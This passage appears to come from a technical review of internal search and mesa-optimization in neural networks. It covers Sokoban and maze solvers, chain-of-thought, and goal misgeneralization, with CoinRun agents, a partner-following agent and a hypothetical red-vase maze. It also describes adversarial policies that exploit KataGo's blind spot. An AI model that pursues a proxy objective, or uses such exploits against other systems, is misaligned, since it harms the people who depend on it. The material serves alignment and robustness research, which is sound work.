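How the mechanism works is clearer than whether it counts as search. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. They could not find a value for each plan, and the benefit of thinking time did not track how much work a standard search algorithm needed. The 2025 work calls the same kind of network a mesa-optimizer.

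The network meets the definition of internal search given above. Its candidates are pieces of path, which it tests against the walls and targets and keeps or discards depending on the result. But it doesn't score complete plans, and a path's strength is a poor indicator of its length. It usually picks the shorter of two routes because the shorter one connects first. When the researchers started it with two unfinished routes, each missing two squares, it chose the one with 13 squares over the one with 7.

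Four other networks trained from different random starting weights had the same main parts, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run. But Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels. They also could not explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why a slight change to an obstacle's shape or the player's position sometimes changes its plan.

### When the plan fades

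The network's layers can process a board of any size, but its output stage only fits the 10 by 10 grids (including the outer walls) used in training. To test it on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output stage with a small probe that reads the next move. The modified network solved 64 of 484 published levels that were larger than the training grid in both dimensions. The probe agreed with the original output stage only 78 percent of the time on medium-difficulty levels, so some of the failures may come from the probe rather than the planning.

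The result was clearer on a simple test level, a single zigzag corridor where the route is obvious but long. The network solved every version up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however long it computed.

The path channels explain why extra time did not help. On a 40 by 40 level, the planned path faded after 10 to 15 squares. Training had never required much longer paths, so the extension kernels were only strong enough for short ones. In a simplified model where each extension multiplies the signal by 0.85, the signal falls to 9 percent of its starting strength after 15 squares, and running the network for longer can't restore it.

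Taufeeque and colleagues then strengthened the weights that update the memory. Multiplying them by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25 and the 40 by 40 level without further training. It still failed on larger levels because the plan faded again. A factor of 1.4 made the network unstable on a 40 by 40 level. It got stuck in a loop and could no longer erase bad paths, and its activations changed chaotically. The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the successful factor, but its detailed account gives 1.2. In the simplified model, a factor of 1.2 raises the multiplier from 0.85 to 1.02, which roughly preserves the signal. A factor of 1.4 raises it to 1.19, and the signal grows almost fourteenfold over 15 squares.

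The network had therefore learned a procedure that works on larger boards, but its settings suited small ones. The one-number optimizer described earlier had the same problem, since its step size was right only for the curvatures in its training data. The researchers could repair the network because they knew which weights extended the path. Scaling all the weights, or just the kernels of the path channels, worked less well.

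### Small mazes and large ones

Mazes allow a more direct test, because researchers can generate them in any size. A network typically receives a picture of a maze and has to mark the route from start to end. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) trained recurrent networks on small mazes and found that they solved more large mazes than networks without recurrence did. The difference grew when the recurrent networks ran for more steps.

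However, these gains were modest, and too many steps made the answers worse. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this overthinking. The earlier solvers read the maze only at the start, then worked only on their own state. Small errors in the state accumulated over many steps until it no longer described the maze.

They made two changes. The first, called recall, gives the network the original maze again at every step. Newton's method also uses its input, x, at every step, which is why it can recover from a bad guess. The second change is to run the network for a random number of steps during training, then reward it for progress over a further random number of steps, without adjusting the weights for the earlier ones. Because the network can't rely on the step number, it has to learn an update that is useful at any point.

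With both changes, a network trained on 9 by 9 mazes with at most 30 steps solved 97 percent of 59 by 59 mazes. Without the change in training it solved 83 percent, and without recall it failed completely. The network with both changes also solved 74 percent of 201 by 201 mazes when it ran for thousands of steps. Most of its failures at that size were near misses, with a single wrong pixel in its answers to 20 of the 100 test mazes.

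Bansal and colleagues also interfered with the network while it was running. They let it work on one maze for 50 steps, then replaced its state with the state from a different maze. The network with recall returned to the right solution for the original maze. When they moved the end point of a maze it had already solved, it corrected the route within a few steps. Both results suggest that the network keeps using the problem to correct its state.

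The results on chess puzzles were much weaker. The two changes improved accuracy by 4 percent on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training and kept it from declining over many steps. A harder chess puzzle may require knowledge that the network didn't learn from the easy ones, whereas a larger maze requires more of the same work.

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) asked whether the maze solvers had really learned to solve mazes. All the earlier tests had changed only the size of the mazes. The training mazes had no loops, and each started at a dead end. Knutson and colleagues varied these properties separately. They tested the network of Bansal and colleagues and a second design, PI-Net, which they ran until its state stopped changing.

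| Change from the training mazes | Recurrent network | PI-Net | Do more steps help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (9 by 9) | 100% | 100% | Not needed |
| Larger, up to 99 by 99 | 100% | Falls above 59 by 59 | Yes |
| Start need not be a dead end (9 by 9) | 72% | 94% | No |
| Some loops | Falls rapidly | Falls rapidly | No, beyond 30 steps |

The recurrent network solved every maze of up to 99 by 99 squares but failed on more than a quarter of 9 by 9 mazes with a different starting point. A person would hardly notice that change and would see the 99 by 99 mazes as much further from the training data.

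The failures on loops revealed that the network works like a simple method called dead-end filling. This method blocks any square with only one open neighbour, except the start and end, and repeats this until nothing changes. In a maze without loops, only the route remains. A loop has no dead ends, so the method leaves it in the answer. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, the network's output matched dead-end filling 98.8 percent of the time, including cases where the method gives the wrong answer.

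This also explains why extra steps help on large mazes, which have longer dead ends to fill. Extra steps can't help with a loop, because it has no dead end to fill. But dead-end filling would solve mazes that start at a junction, and the network often fails on them, so it has learned only an approximation of the method.

Dead-end filling is an algorithm but not a search, because it never proposes or compares routes. A network can therefore solve mazes over a hundred times larger in area than its training mazes by running for longer, without searching in the sense used here. Solving larger mazes this way is good evidence that a network has an internal algorithm, but it doesn't show which algorithm.

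Training on more varied mazes helped networks handle loops but made them worse at larger mazes. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9 by 9 mazes, a small share of which contained loops. Overall accuracy rose sharply, but the networks' errors no longer matched any method that the researchers could identify. The more varied training set seems to have favoured something less regular than the simple, scalable algorithm favoured by the simpler set.

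They also tested the idea that a good solver settles into a fixed state when it has finished. PI-Net always settled but made mistakes on large mazes. The recurrent network usually alternated between two internal states while its answer stayed correct, so a rule that stops the computation when the state stops changing would never stop it. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) uses the network's certainty instead, though only in training. Its maze solver runs for 50 steps and learns from two of them, the one with the lowest error and the one at which it is most certain.

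### Tiny networks that revise their answers

In 2025, recurrent networks solved some puzzles that were very hard for large language models of the time. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 27 million parameters and two recurrent parts, one of which updates more slowly than the other. The network produces a complete answer, then repeatedly revises it. After training on about 1,000 examples, it solved 55 percent of a set of very hard Sudokus. It also scored 40 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids.

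The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, found in 2025 that most of the gain came from repeated revision, and that an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points when it replaced the two-part hierarchy. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) used a single two-layer network with at most 7 million parameters. The network keeps a current answer and a separate working state, updates the working state several times, and then uses it to improve the answer. This tiny recursive model solved 87 percent of the same Sudokus and scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1.

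*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) shows that the hierarchical model can fail on a Sudoku with a single empty square, because it doesn't always stay at a correct answer after reaching it. On hard puzzles, its answers either stayed wrong for several steps and then suddenly became right, or settled on a wrong solution. Ren and Liu conclude that the model is guessing. They raised its accuracy from 54.5 to 96.9 percent by training on more varied puzzles and combining the results of many runs that used altered inputs and different versions of the network.

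"Guessing" and "searching" overlap here, since many conventional solvers also improve one candidate until it gets stuck, then restart from somewhere else. But the hierarchical model lacks a reliable test of its own candidate. In Sudoku, such a test just requires checking the rows, columns and boxes, and a solver that applied it would not stop at a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

### Text as the working state

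A language model that writes out its reasoning is also a recurrent system. Its state is the text so far. Each pass reads the text and adds one token, and the same weights then process the longer text:

s ← s followed by F(s)

The problem stays at the top of the text, so the language model has recall without any change to its design. Its earlier attempts also stay in the text. The Sokoban network has to erase a bad path to make room for another, while a language model can write down a plan, find a fault in it and go back to an earlier point. The text can include both the candidate plans and the model's evaluation of them, though it doesn't necessarily record everything the model computes.

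Writing out steps greatly extends what a model can do. Xu and colleagues' models solved 20-step path problems this way, but only problems of a few steps in a single pass. Transformers can also learn to write out successive steps of gradient descent. Such a procedure may still fail off-distribution, which is hard to test in commercial models because outsiders don't know what is in their training data.

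Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small transformers from scratch. The models had to apply two operations in a row to a four-letter string and write out the intermediate result. One operation shifted each letter a fixed distance along the alphabet, and the other moved the letters to new positions. The models were perfect on combinations they had practised but almost never right on a combination left out of training, even though they had practised both operations. They also failed on strings one letter longer or shorter.

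These models wrote out steps but did not learn a procedure they could apply to a new combination. The result shows that written reasoning does not generalize automatically. It is weaker evidence about the limits of large models, because the transformers were tiny and were trained on few combinations.

A mathematical result from January 2026 shows what a larger system could do. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes a proof found by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro together with Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that searches for proofs in the formal language Lean. The problem concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!. The theorem states that, for any positive constants C₁ < C₂, infinitely many such triples satisfy

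C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n

with a and b both a substantial fraction of n. A computer checked every step of the proof. Nobody had published a solution before, so no training set could have contained one. The overall strategy does resemble earlier work by Erdős and by the mathematician Carl Pomerance, so the system combined familiar ideas in a new proof. Zhao's small transformers had failed at a much simpler kind of recombination. AI systems have since solved far more famous problems.

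### Imitation and its limits

Millidge, who had classified reinforcement learning methods as iterative or amortized, has also argued that a model fitted to human text can't reliably do better than that text. Such a model learns which texts are probable given its training data. Suppose someone asks it for a textbook from 2100 that solves a problem nobody has solved yet. The most accurate continuation is what people today would write if they imagined such a book. More data and computation make the imitation more accurate, so they bring the model no closer to a real solution, which it could produce only through a lucky error.

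The argument is sound for pure imitation, except that an imitator can do better than a typical person by always giving its most probable answer. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60 percent of the time and make many different mistakes otherwise. A perfect imitator that samples its answers will also be right 60 percent of the time, but one that always gives its most probable answer will be right every time. That is still no better than a vote among the people. Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer, which remained much weaker than the engine it learned from, is closer to what Millidge expects.

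The argument assumes that the training signal comes from imitation, which isn't true of reinforcement learning. The Sokoban network never saw a human solution. Its training rewarded whatever solved the level, including walking in circles to gain time. Developers train reasoning models in a similar way, by rewarding written solutions that lead to correct answers. These models start from human text, but a useful step that people rarely write can become common if training rewards it.

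Search can go beyond imitation even without further training. If a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a thousand, it will find at least one in 5,000 independent attempts with probability

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

A proof checker such as Lean can then pick out the correct one. Millidge's argument allows for this, since he attributes the limit to amortized optimization and considers written-out reasoning a basic form of direct optimization. The Erdős proof therefore refutes the broader conclusion that a system built on a model of human text can't discover anything new, but it doesn't refute the claim about imitation.

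How much search helps depends heavily on how accurately the attempts are checked. Suppose the checker is a reader who accepts every correct proof but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. If one attempt in a thousand is correct, only about 9 percent of the accepted proofs are correct, and making more attempts does not improve that share.

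## When search follows a wrong objective

A search returns whatever its test scores highest, so a wrong test can make a good search reliably produce bad results. Most of the failures described so far were losses of accuracy. For example, the straight line gave 34 as the square root of 100, an answer that is useless for any purpose. But a solver can also stay competent on unfamiliar problems while pursuing an objective that matched the intended one only in training.

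### Two objectives that agree in training

Hubinger and colleagues described this second failure for internal optimizers, networks that search using an objective they represent. They call a network pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not on all the data it may later receive. On unfamiliar problems, they write, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

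Their example is an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, and we can suppose nothing else is. The agent could then have learned to seek either doors or red things. In a new maze with a blue door and a red vase, the first objective would lead it to the door and the second to the vase.

| Where the agent ends up | Score for reaching a door | Score for reaching something red |
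|---|---|---|
| Training maze, red door | 1 | 1 |
| Training maze, anywhere else | 0 | 0 |
| New maze, blue door | 1 | 0 |
| New maze, red vase | 0 | 1 |

Every route through every training maze scores the same under both objectives, so the reward can't favour either. In the new maze, an agent that searches for routes to red things will find its way to the vase around walls it has never seen, and a better search will only get it there sooner. An agent that could no longer navigate would get stuck or wander instead.

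Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in one agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another. It could observe its own reward, but it kept following and scored worse than if it had stood still.

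The second failure is goal misgeneralization. Under Shah's definition, the system's behaviour fits a goal other than the one its designers intended, but the system is still capable of the intended behaviour, meaning that a little extra training or a different prompt would produce it.

### CoinRun

The best-known experiments use CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on computer-generated levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

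An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would collect the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed the coin less often than this baseline. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023) put a standard agent's advantage at 3.63 percent, and suggested that even this might come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from attraction to the coin.

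Varying the training levels reduced this failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of them, the agents collected it far more often in the test.

To find out what the agents had learned instead, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached such a wall, it kept going right, through the wall. This is odd because the critic, the component that predicts future reward and helps train the actor that chooses moves, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those values. The actor had therefore learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, rather than the coin.

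### When only a few levels reveal the difference

In the original experiment, no training level distinguished the coin from the end of the level. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked what happens when a few levels do. Suppose that the score in each level lies between 0 and 1, and that the two goals part in a share α of the training levels. An agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal then loses at most

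1 × α + 0 × (1 − α) = α

of the best possible average score. Training stops somewhere short of the optimum, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, the agent with the wrong goal is among the acceptable results. This is the earlier point about average losses and rare problems, applied to goals.

The theorem shows only that such an agent could result, so they also ran experiments. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. Ordinary training produced mice that ran to the corner wherever the cheese was, until about 10 percent of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another maze, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and it was enough for 1 percent of the training levels to have the cheese off the dish. Together with the 2 percent in CoinRun, these results suggest that no single share of such levels is safe for every task.

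Their remedy selects training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. A mouse that always runs to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it is elsewhere, so levels with the cheese elsewhere soon make up more of its training. They proved that an agent that nearly minimizes its worst-case regret also scores nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available levels, which rules out this failure.

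Practical versions fell short of the theorem's guarantee. The strongest one, which received each level's best possible score from a separate program, remained robust at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. Versions that had to estimate the best score from experience were less reliable, and one of them did worse than ordinary training in a game of keys and chests. The method also needs some revealing levels in training, with a correct reward in them.

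The keys-and-chests game shows how a useful step can turn into a goal. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, chests were twice as common as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys were twice as common as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem. Its agent solved every maze in which it needed a key to open a door, but a useless key still influenced its behaviour when there was no door.

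### Why this does not prove internal search

A fixed rule such as "run right, and jump over whatever is in the way" would explain everything the CoinRun agent did, and such a rule doesn't represent or evaluate alternatives. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without an internal optimizer and that their work does not demonstrate one.

The agent's behavior at the permeable wall is evidence against one kind of search. If the agent had chosen its moves by comparing the critic's values for the resulting positions, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The experiment can't rule out that the agent was searching with some other evaluation.

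Langosco and colleagues also tried to define goal-directed behaviour precisely. They compared how probable an agent's path was if the agent was heading for some destination with how probable it was under a general class of fixed policies. In a small grid, a path to the wrong square had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the first assumption and 30 under the second, so the first explained it much better. For a policy that had memorized one route and was lost elsewhere, the figures were 72 and 69, so the second fit slightly better. The test separates these two failures well, but it uses only the path, so a table of stored routes to the wrong square would also pass.

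Shah's definition likewise doesn't require the system to represent a goal, and one of his group's examples involves no reinforcement learning on the task. The group showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown values before working out a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" It may have had the goal of asking at least one question before answering, but imitation of the examples explains the behaviour just as well.

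Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from what a system does, from the mesa-objective, which an internal optimizer uses. Only identifying the mesa-objective requires evidence from inside the network.

### How a Go program's search inherits an error

KataGo, a very strong open-source program for the board game Go, uses a search that its designers built in. Like Leela in chess, it has a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search that uses both. The search uses the exact rules but can rarely follow a line to the end of the game, so in practice it maximizes the network's estimate.

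Searching through more candidates also creates more opportunities for error. Suppose one plan in a thousand is bad but gets an excellent estimate. By the same calculation as for the 5,000 proof attempts, a search through 5,000 independent plans has a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one such plan, and it will rank that plan above an accurately rated one. An opponent can make this worse by steering towards positions that the network misjudges.

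In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network while planning its moves. The first version won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into passing too early. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely, so they trained a second version against the corrected program, with about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

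The second version found a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary loses to human amateurs.

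The table shows how much additional search helped. A visit is one step in which the search adds a position to its tree. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 72% |

Increasing the search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 visits to ten million, raised KataGo's win rate from under 3 percent to 28 percent. Both win rates come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by ten points or more, and ten million visits can take over an hour per move on good home hardware. More search helps here because playing out legal moves eventually leads to the capture. But if 95 percent of the visits stop before the capture, with an estimated win probability of 0.99, and only 5 percent reach the loss, the average is still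 0.94 and the position looks won.

When KataGo loses its stones, one component performs badly in an unusual kind of position, and the search works properly but relies on that component's errors. This is not a clear case of goal misgeneralization, since losing the stones doesn't achieve some other goal. The chess network failed in the opposite way, because its look-ahead found winning sacrifices and its later layers then rejected them.

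Two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, share the weakness. Without any adjustment, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

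KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a later network using only 32 visits. But a further-trained version of the adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring of stones.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the third, they used a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. If this local processing caused the blind spot, the change should have removed it. The table shows how newly trained ring-capturing adversaries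 did against each version. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
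| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries differ from row to row, so the table doesn't rank the defences precisely. Practice positions and the nine rounds both made KataGo safe, or nearly safe, against the attacks it had trained on. The transformer had not trained on any attacks, and at 512 visits it lost 2.5 percent of its games to the original adversary. None of the three defences stopped a new attack. The rings in the new attacks differed mainly in size and in the stones inside them, and a human player can handle them all the same way. The networks that trained on attacks had apparently learned to recognize particular rings without learning the general rule.

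Tseng and colleagues also found a different exploit, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and so loses a much larger fight. The adversary using it won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search. Another adversary beat the network from the nine rounds in 81 percent of games at 512 visits and only 4 percent at 4,096. Search therefore protects well against some evaluation errors but only weakly against others.

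The defences did make attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually succeed. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

### Are amortized systems safer?

Millidge has argued that the difference between direct and amortized optimization matters for safety. A direct optimizer with more time or computing power can find solutions unlike anything it has produced before, so its safety depends almost entirely on having the right objective. An amortized system can only generalize from its training data, so its behaviour on new problems should stay close to its past behaviour. More computation should only make it a more accurate model of the data, which would make it safer if the data contain little dangerous behaviour. He adds that the performance of such systems improves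 smoothly with their size and data, following scaling laws, so developers should be able to forecast their behaviour before release, and sudden jumps in ability should be less likely. He regards misgeneralization as the main remaining risk, and expects advanced systems to combine both kinds of optimization.

The experiments above support part of this. The CoinRun agent stayed close to its past behaviour by running to the right-hand end, and the agent with the misleading partner did exactly what it had learned to do. But both failed for that reason. Similar actions can have very different results in a new situation, so staying close to past behaviour guarantees safety only if the situation has not changed in a way that matters.

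KataGo's network, the amortized part of the system, lost every game to the ring attack when it played alone, and adding direct optimization through search reduced the losses. This doesn't refute Millidge's general concern, because KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go, which can expose a bad estimate. In the maze with the red vase, nothing would correct a search for red things, and more computation would make it better at pursuing the wrong objective.

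One reply to Millidge is that any behaviour can be described as fitting a distribution. A network could be fitted to the moves of a ruthless planner, so an amortized system isn't necessarily benign. KataGo's network, for example, learned to imitate the results of a search for winning moves. The reply is correct about safety, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of system are the same. A fixed network gives the same answer however long the user waits, while KataGo's choices change as its search grows from one visit to ten million.

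A second reply is that scaling laws forecast average performance on data like the training data and give little information about performance on other data. The evidence here strongly supports this. If only one training level in a thousand separates two goals, agents that pursue them perfectly differ by at most 0.001 in average training score, however differently they behave elsewhere. KataGo's growing strength did not reveal its weakness either. The ring-capturing adversary also beat a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but did not work well against an even earlier and weaker one.

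Off-distribution behaviour may still be predictable by other means. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents then had a second stage of training with another object. Brown and Young tested each agent's choices between objects in 276 pairs and gave each object a score for each agent. They used these scores to predict which object in a new pair the agent would choose more often, with 89.7 percent accuracy.

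They also predicted each agent's preferences from its training. Their model gives each colour and shape a value, and training on an object raises the values of its features until they add up to a fixed level. Suppose the level is 4 and all features learn equally fast. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A red ring then starts at 2, so a second stage of training on red rings adds 1 to red and 1 to ring. The red cross is now worth 3 + 2 = 5 and the red ring 3 + 1 = 4, so the agent prefers the goal it learned first. Real agents also kept values from the first stage, and a feature shared by both goals held back the learning of new features.

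The full model has 57 settings for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. This is good evidence that the choices are predictable, but not that they can be forecast from training performance, because the settings were fitted to off-distribution tests of similar agents. The settings may not carry over to other tasks. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, but agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

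The third reply is that training may produce an internal optimizer without anyone noticing, so a system that looks amortized from outside may in fact be a direct optimizer. Millidge accepts this possibility but considers powerful search unlikely within a single pass because of the limits on depth and branching discussed earlier. The small transformer that tests truth assignments shows that a single pass can contain some search, and the Sokoban network shows that repeated passes can build and revise plans. None of this work, including the maze and CoinRun experiments, demonstrates a powerful search for a wrong objective.

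The part about going unnoticed is well founded, because a rule for running right and an internal search for the right-hand end could earn the same reward in every CoinRun training level and miss the same coins in the test. But in levels where running right leads to a dead end, the rule would leave the agent stuck, while the search could find a way round and continue past the coin.
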